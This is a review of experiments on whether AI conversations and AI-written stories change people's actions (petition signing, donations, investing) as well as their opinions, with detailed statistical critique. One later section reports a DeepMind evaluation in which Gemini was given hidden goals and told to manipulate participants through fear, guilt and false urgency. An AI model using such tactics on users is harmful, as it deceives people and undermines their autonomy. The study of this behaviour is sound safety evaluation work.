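Signing rose by 7 percentage points more in Study 2 than in Study 1. This may be partly because the researchers wrote the new instructions specifically to produce action. But they also gave some models in both studies the same fact-heavy instruction, and its effect rose too, from about 12 to about 16 points. So the newer models or the changed set of petitions probably also contributed.

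### The comparison was a chat about something else

The researchers asked all participants for their opinion of the petition before the chat and invited them to sign it afterwards, so the comparison group knew about it. But that group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling, and learned nothing about the issue from the conversation. The 19.7 points are therefore the effect of a persuasive conversation about a petition compared with no conversation about it.

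The petition experiments are strong evidence that an AI conversation can make people act, but they don't test whether it does so better than a factual text, because no one in them read a short page explaining what the petition asked for and why. Such a page might have produced many of the same signatures, much as the brochure in the large American HPV trial raised intentions by most of the amount the chatbot did.

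### Facts were better at changing opinions than at producing signatures

The petition experiments come closest to that comparison in Study 2, which tested different instructions to the model and built on earlier research into opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. That work and other research suggested that models change opinions largely by making many factual claims in a conversation. In Study 2, Hewitt and the petition team tested whether the same approach leads people to act. They instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, each tested with about 1,000 participants.

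| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any of the other seven as it saw fit | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the participant plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the participant from shared values to an explicit pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
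| Identity labelling | Describe the participant as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Have the participant imagine regretting doing nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Information on impact | Give evidence of what individual actions achieve | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 pp |

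The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the weakest at producing signatures. The pattern was similar in Study 1, where the fact-heavy instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. Signing rose by about 12 percentage points with the fact-heavy instruction and 13 with the other prompts.

The participants' own reports fit this. After the conversation, they rated how much new information they had learned. Across the conditions in Study 1 (each a combination of a model and a type of instruction), the average rating correlated strongly with the effect on support for the petition (r = 0.87) but not with the effect on signing it (r = −0.15). A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlations in Study 2 were 0.85 and −0.16.

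The fact-heavy conversation still moved people to act. It raised signing by 16.2 pp, about two thirds as much as the combined strategy, and ranked last among eight strategies that all worked. The gap between the highest and lowest of eight estimates is also partly luck, because chance probably raised the highest and lowered the lowest. A fairer comparison is with the average of the other seven strategies, about 20 pp, which gives a shortfall of about 4 points. In Study 1 the shortfall was only about 1 point, well within the range of chance.

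The strategy that gave information on impact also used facts, but they were about what a signature or a donation achieves, and that strategy did not come last. None of these conversations was a factual text, because even the fact-heavy model had instructions to get a signature and could answer whatever the participant said. A neutral page on the voting system might do worse than that model, because it doesn't ask for anything, or nearly as well, because it contains much of the same information.

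The strategies differed far more in their effects on opinion than on signing. Support for the petition rose by 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and for some strategies Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues could not distinguish the change from zero. Yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. If they had measured only support, they would have reported that some strategies had no detectable effect.

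### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

A conversation can get people to sign a petition without changing their opinions if they already agreed with it. Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes what people think, and mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think. For example, a campaign that knocks on its own supporters' doors on election day is mobilising them.

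Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found effects on opinion mainly among people who had not supported the petition at the start, and effects on behaviour mainly among those who had. In Study 1, they counted people as supporters if they had answered above 5 on the seven-point scale.

Part of this pattern could come from the opinion scale. Someone who starts at 7 out of 7 can't move any higher, so supporters have little room to show a change of opinion. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. But the comparison was exploratory, meaning they had not planned it as a main test before seeing the data. It also compared two kinds of people rather than two randomly assigned messages, so supporters may have differed from the others in ways besides their opinion.

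The division would explain why facts helped change opinions but gave no advantage in getting signatures. Someone who has never thought about the voting system may need reasons before changing an answer about it. People who have wanted electoral reform for years already have reasons and need only an occasion to act, which any of the eight conversations could provide. The Chinese vaccine trial, in which bookings rose but willingness did not, fits this pattern.

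If a message produces signatures mainly by prompting people who already agree, a plain reminder with a link might also prompt many of them. In a comparison with a factual text, the facts would then matter less than whether the text asks readers to do something. A trial could test this by adding the same request and link to the factual text.

### Are effects on opinion and action unrelated?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues claim more broadly that effects on attitudes and behaviour are uncorrelated, so research on opinions alone "may generalize poorly to behaviour". If they are right, knowing which of two messages changes opinions more is little help in predicting which would produce more action. That would affect most research on AI persuasion.

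On average, the AI conversations affected both support and signing. The claim is about whether the conversations that were better at changing one were also better at changing the other. To test this, the researchers plotted each condition's effect on support against its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in Study 1 (five models with three types of instruction each) and 0.18 across the eight in Study 2 (one for each strategy). Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

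The number of participants is impressive, but the number that matters for a correlation between conditions is the number of conditions. An approximate confidence interval shows how little 15 or 8 can settle. The usual method first converts the correlation r into a quantity z whose margin of error is easy to calculate, where k is the number of conditions:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(k − 3)

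In Study 1, z is 0.05, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √12, or 0.29. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. The same steps give a much wider range for Study 2.

| | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Study 2 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.78 |
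| Both, if the true correlation is the same | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The data are compatible with no relationship at all, but also with a correlation of 0.5, which would make opinion a useful if imperfect guide to action. They are also compatible with a moderate negative correlation, which would mean that the messages that change opinions most tend to produce the fewest signatures. The researchers found no correlation, but their results don't rule one out. They would have needed about 29 conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

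The intervals may even be too narrow, because the calculation treats the conditions as independent when the 15 conditions in Study 1 shared five models and three types of instruction. The data do, however, count against a very close relationship between opinion change and signing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between learning and opinion change across the same 15 conditions, and they would almost certainly have detected an equally strong correlation between opinion change and signing.

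There is a further problem, because each point on the plot is itself an estimate. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, studied it at Netflix, where analysts use quick measures such as viewing activity to predict slow ones such as whether subscribers stay. They show that when effects are small, the way two estimated effects vary together is a mixture:

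observed covariance = true covariance + covariance of the noise

Making each experiment larger shrinks the last term, but adding more experiments of the same size does not remove it. This noise can distort a correlation in either direction. Random error that affects only one of the measures pulls the correlation towards zero. But in the petition experiments the same people supplied both measures, so a condition that happened to get unusually agreeable participants would score high on both, which pushes the correlation up.

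In Study 2, noise in the signing results was probably a minor problem. The researchers' test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effects on signing gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 expected by chance. This implies that roughly two thirds of the variation between strategies was real. If the errors in the two measures were unrelated, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as about 0.4. Having only eight strategies limited the estimate of the correlation more than the noise did.

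Study 1 is harder to interpret. With about 430 people in each condition, the standard error of each effect on signing was around 2 percentage points, and the effects may not have differed by much more than that. If all 15 conversations were about equally good at getting signatures, there were almost no differences for opinion change to predict. The correlation would then be close to zero even if opinion change reliably distinguished good messages from useless ones.

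However, an older paper, O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It compared outcomes within each of 317 studies, which covered 22 choices in writing a message. O'Keefe concluded that a campaign can pretest its messages by asking about intentions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues cite the paper among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, although its conclusion better supports the opposite view.

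Both results could be right. Over hundreds of studies, two versions of a message may differ by a similar average amount on opinions and on behaviour, even if eight particular strategies rank differently on the two measures. The petition experiments also measured agreement with a petition, which is further from behaviour than the intention to sign it. O'Keefe recommends measuring intentions, having found them to be an especially good guide to behaviour. This is mildly reassuring for the vaccination and screening trials, which asked about intentions, but less so for studies that ask only whether people favour a policy.

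### What support for a policy can show

An experiment that didn't involve AI shows what can go wrong when researchers measure only policy support. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The comparison group read a literary passage. Participants rated their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes. They could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching up to eight pages for particular combinations of digits. Each completed page paid for one tree.

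Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points out of 100, so a researcher who measured only policy support would have recommended it. But the letter also appeared to reduce the number of trees planted. Messages that aroused negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1 percentage points, and also appeared to reduce tree planting. None of the 11 interventions increased planting in the main analysis.

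The likely reason is the time the interventions took, more than attitudes to trees. Those that reduced planting were also the longest, and people who have spent ten minutes on a letter may not want to spend several more looking at digits. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time participants had spent, five other interventions led to more planting than the literary passage. That analysis was exploratory, and it loses some of the protection of random assignment because people partly choose how long to spend.

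An experiment that compares an AI conversation with a factual page could easily have the same problem. If the conversation takes seven minutes and the page takes two, a task that requires further effort will put the conversation at a disadvantage. Signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus takes only a moment. In the petition experiments, the comparison group also chatted, so neither group should have been much more tired than the other when the clicking task began.

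Policy support is still a reasonable outcome to measure. Carbon taxes and smoking bans need public backing, and most citizens will do no more about them than vote or answer a poll. If the claim is that an AI message increases support for a carbon tax more than a fact sheet does, the right measure is a rating of the tax. Bai and colleagues asked that kind of question about GPT-3 and measured policy support directly.

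Results on support can mislead when used to predict action. Suppose an AI message beats a fact sheet by 3 points on support because it contains more facts. In the petition experiments, extra facts of that kind brought no extra signatures. Now suppose the two tie on support. The AI message may still get more signatures from people who already supported the policy, even though their support ratings would barely change. Readers of such studies tend to be alert to the first mistake, but a tie can mislead them just as easily.

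Researchers can easily add a measure of action to an opinion survey. A survey about a carbon tax can end with a link to a real petition on the tax, or let participants donate part of their bonus to a group campaigning for it, with the same wording for everyone. If the researchers also preregister separate analyses for existing supporters and everyone else, they can see whether the AI message changed minds or prompted existing supporters to act.

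## Testing an AI-written story against a factual report

Of the experiments on AI-written stories, the climate letters study by Powdthavee and colleagues comes closest to testing whether such a story moves people more than a factual text. It measured policy support and a gift of real money, and its comparison group read a report about the same future rather than an unrelated text. The researchers expected the letters to do better than the report, and letters from the parent's own child to do best. They found no detectable difference on either outcome.

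### Three accounts of the year 2050

The participants were American parents with a child aged 15 or under. A computer assigned each of them to read a report, letters from a stranger living in 2050, or letters from their own child as an adult. GPT-4 wrote the letters. Parents in the last group first entered their child's name, age, gender and location and picked an avatar for the child. In the published example, Pat, now 35, writes to "dad" from Boston.

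Participants in all three groups could read about two futures, one in which most of the public supports a package of climate policies and one in which most people reject it. Powdthavee and colleagues based both on En-ROADS, an online simulator that projects how climate policies would affect emissions and temperatures. They wanted all three groups to get the same content, with only its presentation differing. In the child's letters, Pat gets married under trees planted in 2030 if the policies go ahead, and indoors because of the bad air if they don't. The stranger's letters describe community gatherings instead of the wedding.

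The factual report is a bulleted "Status Report from 2050" with no sources and no figures from the simulator. In its gloomy version, temperatures exceed the worst projections, although the researchers based that future on a scenario called "Middle of the Road". So the experiment compares an imagined future told as a story with one told as a list. It didn't test a page of present-day climate data, which might have done better or worse than either.

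The content also differs more than the researchers intended. The letters explain how each future came about. In the gloomy letter, fossil fuel companies run misinformation campaigns, coal plants get extensions, and politicians reverse the agreed cuts in military spending within a few years. The report has only one line about the industry keeping its dominance. The hopeful letter from the stranger is also about three times as long as the hopeful report.

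After reading, parents answered questions about the two futures and about their own feelings. They then rated their support for the whole package from 1 to 7. The package included heavy taxes on coal and oil, subsidies for renewable and nuclear energy, more energy efficiency, less deforestation, higher income tax and lower military spending. Finally, parents chose whether to keep the 50-cent bonus or give it away. They could not split it.

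### No detectable gain in support or giving

The main analysis covers the 1,654 parents who opened both futures.

| | Report | Stranger's letters | Child's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for the package (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Difference from the report (95% interval) | – | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Gave away the 50 cents | 46.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Difference from the report (95% interval) | – | +3 pp (−2 to 9) | +4 pp (−2 to 10) |

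(The shares and the differences don't match exactly, apparently because the paper counts one participant in different groups in different places.)

Support was almost identical in the three groups, and it was high to begin with, so the letters had limited room to raise it. But that can't fully explain the result, because parents were much less keen on some parts of the package. Support for a higher income tax averaged 4.1 after the report and 4.3 after either kind of letter, a difference well within the range of chance. Asked what average tax rate they would accept, parents chose 19.7% after the report, 19.7% after the stranger's letters and 20.3% after the child's. The survey gave the current rate as about 15%.

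Estimated giving was higher with the letters than with the report, but the intervals for both differences include zero. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the letters brought in a few more donors.

Making the letters personal had no detectable additional effect. Parents who got letters written as if from their own child were 0.6 percentage points more likely to give than those who got a stranger's letters, and their support was slightly lower. Powdthavee and colleagues had reason to expect more, because they cite an experiment in which parents invested substantially more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. That experiment involved a real child, whereas Pat is a character with the child's name, in a letter that is otherwise nearly the same as the stranger's. Parents gave the child's letters a lukewarm 4.6 out of 7 for realism,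 though nobody rated the stranger's letters for comparison.

### Did empathy and doubt cancel each other out?

The letters did clearly affect feelings. On a seven-point scale, empathy with people living in 2050 was 0.63 points higher after the stranger's letters than after the report, and 0.54 points higher after the child's. That is an effect size (d) of about 0.4. Readers also rated the hopeful future as less likely, by 0.42 points after the stranger's letters and 0.30 after the child's.

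Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that these responses may have offset each other. The letters may have made parents care more about people in 2050 but also made the good outcome seem harder to achieve, so support did not change. This explanation is appealing because it would mean that the letters need only a more believable hopeful future to increase support.

The evidence comes from path models, which split the effect of a message into routes. The calculation multiplies the change that the letters made in a feeling or belief by the strength of the link between that feeling or belief and support. For the stranger's letters and empathy, this gives:

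0.63 × 0.52 = 0.33

If the link is causal, the extra empathy should have raised support by a third of a point. Since support did not change, something else must then have lowered it by about as much. In the model, this appears as a "direct" effect of −0.31, which is whatever the measured feelings and beliefs don't explain.

Readers' doubt about the hopeful future is too small to account for the gap. Powdthavee and colleagues report group averages and a second model, which allow the same calculation for the other changes in how readers judged the two futures.

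| Change after the stranger's letters | Size of change × link with support | Implied effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful future seemed less likely | −0.42 × 0.25 | −0.11 |
| Hopeful future seemed better | 0.21 × 0.62 | +0.13 |
| Gloomy future seemed worse | −0.16 × −0.22 | +0.04 |

The doubt accounts for only about a third of the missing 0.31 points. The letters also made the hopeful future more attractive, which was enough on its own to offset the doubt. Together, the changes in how parents judged the two futures should have raised support slightly.

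A simpler explanation is that empathy may not have much effect on support. The experiment randomised the letters but not empathy. Parents who already worry about the climate probably feel more for people in 2050 and also support climate policy, which would link the two even if neither affects the other. The model's estimated gain of 0.33 points from the letters would then be false, and the direct effect of −0.31 would be a false loss that offsets it.

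The empathy measure may also favour letters. Readers can more easily feel for people in 2050 after reading a letter from one of them than after reading a bulleted list, whether or not that feeling affects their views on taxes. Motivation to act was much more closely linked to support than fear was, but the letters did not change motivation, which averaged 3.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

The donation result is consistent with the effect on empathy. Each extra point of empathy went with about 5 percentage points more giving, so the stranger's letters, which raised empathy by 0.63 points, should have raised giving by about 3 percentage points (0.63 × 5). The researchers estimated the same increase, with a direct effect of zero. If empathy does increase giving, the increase here was too small for the experiment to detect.

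Powdthavee and colleagues interpret these results cautiously. They had planned the empathy analysis only as exploration and added the analysis of likelihood after seeing the main results. They suggest that showing two contrasting futures may have made the good one seem less achievable. But parents who read the report saw both futures too, so the contrast alone can't explain why the letters raised more doubt. The story of lobbying and broken promises may have raised doubt by giving readers reasons to think that good policies fail. The hopeful letter may also have been too cheerful to believe. Researchers could test the first possibility by removing the lobbying from half of the letters, and the second by making the hopeful letter less cheerful.

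The order of the questions may also have narrowed any difference between the groups in support for the policies. All the parents answered questions about people in 2050 before they rated the policies, which may have prompted those who had read the report to think about future generations as well.

### Changing only the style

A letter differs from a bulleted list in many ways at once. *(Un-)scientifically Spun* (Banerjee and Momsen, 2025) makes a narrower comparison between two styles of writing with the same facts. ChatGPT wrote the texts that the paper calls narratives, so the experiment can't show how well human storytellers do.

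The researchers had ChatGPT write short passages about carbon dioxide and the climate, then restate them in a scientific or an unscientific style. They checked by hand that both versions had the same number of facts in the same order and were about the same length. In one passage, carbon dioxide is "a necessary component for photosynthesis" in the scientific version and "like plant food, ya know?" in the unscientific one.

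Each of 2,346 Americans read one passage about the harms of carbon dioxide, its benefits, or whether the sun might be behind climate change, a question that passage left open. Before and after reading, participants rated how harmful current carbon dioxide levels are, from 0 to 100.

Participants could then do up to ten pages of a tedious task similar to the tree-planting task in the 63-country climate experiment. Each correct page earned €3 for Atmosfair, which offers carbon offsets. The researchers paid out with a probability of only 1%, so a page was worth about 3 cents on average.

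| Passage | Style | Change in rated harm | Pages solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Scientific | +5.3 | 3.69 |
| Harms | Unscientific | +6.6 | 4.17 |
| Benefits | Scientific | −16.5 | 3.72 |
| Benefits | Unscientific | −20.5 | 3.85 |
| Inconclusive | Scientific | +0.9 | 3.85 |
| Inconclusive | Unscientific | +0.2 | 3.89 |

The content of the passage strongly affected beliefs. People who had read about harms gave an average rating of 69.6 afterwards, compared with 46.1 for those who had read about benefits. But the two groups solved almost the same number of pages, 3.9 and 3.8.

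Banerjee and Momsen suggest that people's older beliefs still guided their behaviour. Their data could also mean that concern about carbon dioxide has little to do with how many pages people attempt. Participants who were initially 10 points more concerned attempted only about 0.08 pages more. At that rate, even a 23.5-point gap would produce a difference of about 0.2 pages, too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. A task more closely linked to people's concern might have given a different result.

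The evidence that style matters is weak. The unscientific passage on benefits moved beliefs 4 points further than the scientific one, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if style made no difference. For the passage on harms, the gap in beliefs was only 1.3 points. Readers of the unscientific version of that passage also solved about half a page more, but chance could fairly easily produce that difference too. In a preliminary study, readers had found the scientific versions more credible, but those versions were not more persuasive here.

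The passages have no characters or plot, so neither style is a story. Because everyone read something about the climate, the study can't show whether any of the passages changed effort compared with reading nothing.

### Stories that people made

Banerjee and Momsen cite an experiment on climate change by Morris and colleagues (2019) in which stories about a character's struggles aroused more emotion than a factual account and promoted environmentally friendly behaviour. One experiment is weak evidence about stories in general, but two meta-analyses have pooled comparisons like this one and analysed behaviour separately.

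*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covered films, television and radio dramas. These changed behaviour by 0.21 standard deviations more than no message or an unrelated one (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41), and by 0.14 more than a message that gave equivalent information without a story (−0.16 to 0.44). The advantage over information may well be real, but there are too few studies to establish it.

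Across all outcomes, stories had an average advantage of 0.24 over no message or an unrelated one, and 0.23 over equivalent information. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on only 14 experimental comparisons, mostly from different studies than the first. This is a more likely explanation for the similar figures than information having almost no effect.

An older meta-analysis, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), is more favourable to stories. It pooled experiments in which people saw either a single story or a single non-narrative message, almost always about health. Six of the 14 studies used printed stories, which are closer to the climate letters than films are. Stories affected later behaviour more than non-narrative messages did (d = 0.15, interval 0.01 to 0.28). That figure comes from four studies with 932 people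 in total, so one or two new studies could change it considerably.

The two meta-analyses both estimate an effect on behaviour of about 0.15. When roughly half of people donate, as in the climate letters experiment, that is about 7 percentage points. The AI-written letters raised the share who donated by only 3 or 4 points, but 7 is within the intervals for both estimates, so there is no good evidence that the letters did worse than a typical human-made story. Any advantage that either kind of story has over information seems to be modest.

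Stories may also affect some outcomes more than others. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than narratives did, while narratives had more influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, likewise found that narratives increased people's intentions to act on environmental issues. Narratives also made the risks seem greater, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances.

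If this carries over to AI-written stories, the climate letters should have done better on giving than on policy support. The estimates lean that way but are too imprecise to confirm it.

Rahmani and colleagues also suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they attract an audience. In several of their studies, participants enjoyed the story more than the plain information, but none of the studies that compared the two let people choose whether to watch. The climate letters experiment doesn't test this either, because it paid parents to take part.

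### Writing a letter is a different task from reading one

In the 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, a letter to a future generation raised policy support more than any other intervention tested. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result of the climate letters, because participants wrote the letter themselves.

Participants had to think of a child under five and imagine that child in 2055, at about 30 and with a family. They wrote a letter in 2022 for the family to find one day, describing what they had done and still wanted to do for a healthy planet, and how they wanted future generations to remember them. They had three minutes and were encouraged to write at least 100 words. *Responsibility to future generations* describes a similar exercise, in which people write to someone born today about what they themselves can do to create a sustainable future.

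Someone who writes such a letter has to come up with their own reasons and examples, which they are likely to find convincing. They also describe themselves as someone who acts on climate change, and may then feel uncomfortable opposing a carbon tax a minute later. Parents who read a letter from Pat do none of this. The letter is mostly about what governments and companies did, and it contains no requests or questions for the parent.

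In a second writing task, Vlasceanu and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in 2030 and write a letter to their present self about what they should do. This task resembles the AI letters more closely because the message comes from the future, although participants wrote it themselves. It also raised policy support, at least among people who were not strongly sceptical about climate change at the start. Writing to a future child raised support across nearly the whole range of initial beliefs.

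These results don't establish that writing a letter works and reading one doesn't. The 63-country experiment compared letter-writing with reading a passage from *Great Expectations*, not a report on the climate. The gain was also small, at 2.6 points out of 100, or about 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 7. That is inside the interval for the stranger's letters, so Powdthavee and colleagues could easily have missed an equally large effect from reading them.

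The 63-country experiment included one short factual message, which said that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the climate is changing, mainly because of human activity. Writing a letter raised policy support more than this message did, but the message may have increased tree planting more. It was among the five interventions that increased planting in the exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, and letter-writing was not. This is a reason not to assume that letter-writing would lead to more action than a fact would.

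The evidence on writing is a little more encouraging for donations. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which writing a letter to one's future child increased environmental donations compared with more general messages. They turned to AI partly because writing tasks are hard to use on a large scale. But when a model writes the letter, people no longer have to think about what to say, and that thinking may be what made the writing tasks effective.

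Nobody has yet directly compared an AI-written story with a factual report. An experiment could have some parents write to their child, others read an AI-written letter from the child, and others read a page of facts. All three groups would spend the same number of minutes on this and then face the same choice about 50 cents. A fourth group could answer a model's questions about what they want to do for their child's future, then read a letter the model wrote from their answers.

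## Testing a conversation against fixed information

A chatbot can respond to a parent's doubts as they come up, which a letter from 2050 can't do, and this may give it an advantage over any fixed text. In the HPV vaccine trials, chatbots showed no clear advantage over official material, but those trials mainly measured what parents said they intended to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since run a larger study that compared chatbot conversations with fixed information and then gave people a chance to part with money.

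In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. They tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people, not whether a charity should use it. But their comparison group read about the same subject that the others discussed with the model. Few studies of AI messages and behaviour include such a comparison.

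Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, for example from opposing a policy to supporting it. A computer then assigned about a third of them to turn over six on-screen information cards. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five turns. In every chat the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose the policy. The ordinary chatbot also had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, while the manipulative chatbot had instructions to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt and a false sense of urgency.

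Everyone then marked their position again and got two chances to act on it. One was free, such as agreeing to sign a petition, and the other involved money.

### What people could do with their money

In the policy experiments, each participant considered one of three national issues, which in Britain were tax breaks for private schools, high-speed rail and live facial recognition by the police. The six cards all argued for the same side. Afterwards, participants could say whether they wanted to sign an anonymous petition. They could also give any part of a £3 bonus ($3 or ₹180 elsewhere), in steps of 10%, to a campaign group the researchers had invented. For example, someone who favoured high-speed rail could give to "Transit Forward", and someone who preferred to improve buses could give to "Local Transit First".

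In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund of large companies and a riskier fund of technology companies. The cards gave analysts' views, three in favour of one fund and three against the other. After reading the cards or having the chat, participants divided the money again and the researchers locked their choice. Participants then received another £1 (or a similar sum in their own currency), which they could keep or invest in the strategy they had just chosen. A supposed replay of past markets would double the invested money, leave it unchanged or halve it.

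Participants in the health group picked a problem with sleep, digestion or inflammation and compared two supplements for it. One worked faster but had side effects that were more numerous or less certain. The cards contained three reviews praising one supplement and three criticising the other. Participants could then give up between a fifth and all of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial of the supplement they preferred. The supplements and reviews were invented too.

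### A clear gain in investing, a possible gain in giving

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as counts and odds ratios. The counts give these percentages, with all three countries combined:

| Action | Cards | Ordinary chatbot | Manipulative chatbot | Manipulative chatbot compared with cards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to sign the petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | +6.7 pp (2.9 to 10.6) |
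| Gave to the campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% | +2.6 pp (−0.1 to 5.3) |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% | +2.7 pp (−0.5 to 6.0) |
| Invested the extra money | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% | +10.3 pp (6.1 to 14.4) |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% | +1.1 pp (−2.4 to 4.5) |
| Gave up money for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% | +1.3 pp (−1.3 to 3.9) |

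The donation result matters most to a charity. After the manipulative chat, 175 of 1,193 people gave something, compared with 147 of the 1,218 who had read the cards. The odds ratio is:

(175 ÷ 1,018) ÷ (147 ÷ 1,071) = 1.25

The estimate's confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 1.58, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple comparisons). If the estimate is right, the chatbot brought in about one extra donor for every 38 people.

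The ordinary chatbot produced almost the same share of donors, so it is reasonable to combine the two. Together, 349 of 2,385 people (14.6%) donated after a chat, 2.6 percentage points more than after the cards, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.9. Conversation probably did increase giving slightly, but this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and the analysis does not adjust for the five other actions in the table. Akbulut and colleagues also counted anyone who gave at all, whether 30p or £3, so the counts can't show whether the chats raised more money.

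The effect on investing was much larger and is hard to put down to chance. But investing isn't a sacrifice. Someone who kept the extra £1 had £1. With even odds of doubling or halving it, an investor could expect £1.25 on average:

(0.5 × £2) + (0.5 × £0.50) = £1.25

The steady fund looked even better. British and American participants read that it might gain around 8% in a good year and lose around 2% in a bad one. Under the rules of the replay, a gain above 5% doubled the money, and a loss smaller than 5% left it untouched. According to the description, participants who had put everything in the steady fund could not lose money by investing, yet nearly half of the people who read the cards kept their money. The chats may have helped people understand the offer, or made them more confident in a strategy they had just talked through. Akbulut and colleagues similarly suggest that people engaged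 more deeply with the technical details in conversation than on cards. Such an effect would be useful to a bank, but it is only weak evidence about whether a chatbot can get people to give money away.

Changes in stated opinion were far larger than changes in giving. Among people who initially opposed the policy position presented to them, about 49% switched sides after the manipulative chat and 31% after the cards. The chat's advantage was therefore 18 points for switching sides but under 3 points for donations. In the finance experiments, the advantage was 30 points for switching to the other fund (65% versus 35%) and 10 points for investing real money.

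### Did signing mean that the model had persuaded them?

According to the description of the policy experiments, the petition and the campaign group always matched the participant's final view. If the model argued for high-speed rail and the participant still opposed it at the end, they saw a petition against it, which they could sign without having been persuaded by the model.

Akbulut and colleagues define the outcome differently elsewhere in the paper. In their table of measures, it is the odds of signing a petition that matches the model's goal, and they describe donations the same way. They could have counted every signature, or only signatures from people who ended up on the model's side. The published counts don't show which they did, because both methods would use the same total number of participants.

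If the count included every signature, the extra 6.7 points could come entirely from mobilisation. A few minutes of talking about private schools may make people care more about the subject, whichever side they are on. The petition would then measure how much a conversation increases people's willingness to act, whether or not they support the position the model argued for.

If they counted only signatures on the model's side, some of the increase would follow automatically from the changes of opinion, because more people would have been able to sign the right petition. The paper's counts of changed opinions allow a rough estimate of how many. Suppose that everyone who started neutral or on the side presented to them finished on it. Adding those who switched, about 68.9% of the card readers and 77.4% of the manipulative chatbot's participants would have finished on that side. If people on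 that side were no more willing to sign after a chat than after the cards, the share signing would have risen to:

33.6% × (77.4 ÷ 68.9) = 37.7%

That is 4.1 points more than the card group, while the actual increase was 6.7 points. Changed minds could therefore account for more than half of the extra signatures, and a greater willingness to sign could account for the rest.

The finance and health measures are clearer, and they don't require agreement with the model. Investing in either fund counted, as did trying either supplement. If a model had argued for the steady fund but the participant had invested in technology shares instead, that would still have counted as a success. This matters a great deal to a charity, which doesn't want its chatbot to raise money for the opposing side. A cleaner test would offer everyone the same petition or charity whatever they ended up believing, as Hackenburg,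 Hewitt and colleagues did in their petition experiments.

### How strong were the cards?

The cards were fixed and covered the same issue as the chats, but they argued for one side instead of presenting neutral facts. A participant assigned to the case for police facial recognition read that it leads to faster arrests and helps to find missing children. Only participants assigned to the other side saw the cards against it, which included the wrongful arrests. The study therefore compares two attempts to persuade, one fixed and one conversational. The advantage is that the two are more alike in intent. But the study has no group that read a neutral page, and such readers might have given less than readers of one-sided cards, or more if they trusted the page. It also has no group that received neither cards nor a chat, so the effect of the cards themselves is unknown.

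The cards were also short. All six together came to about 150 words on some British issues and about 300 on some Indian ones, while five chatbot replies can easily contain several times as many. A longer set of cards might have narrowed the gap.

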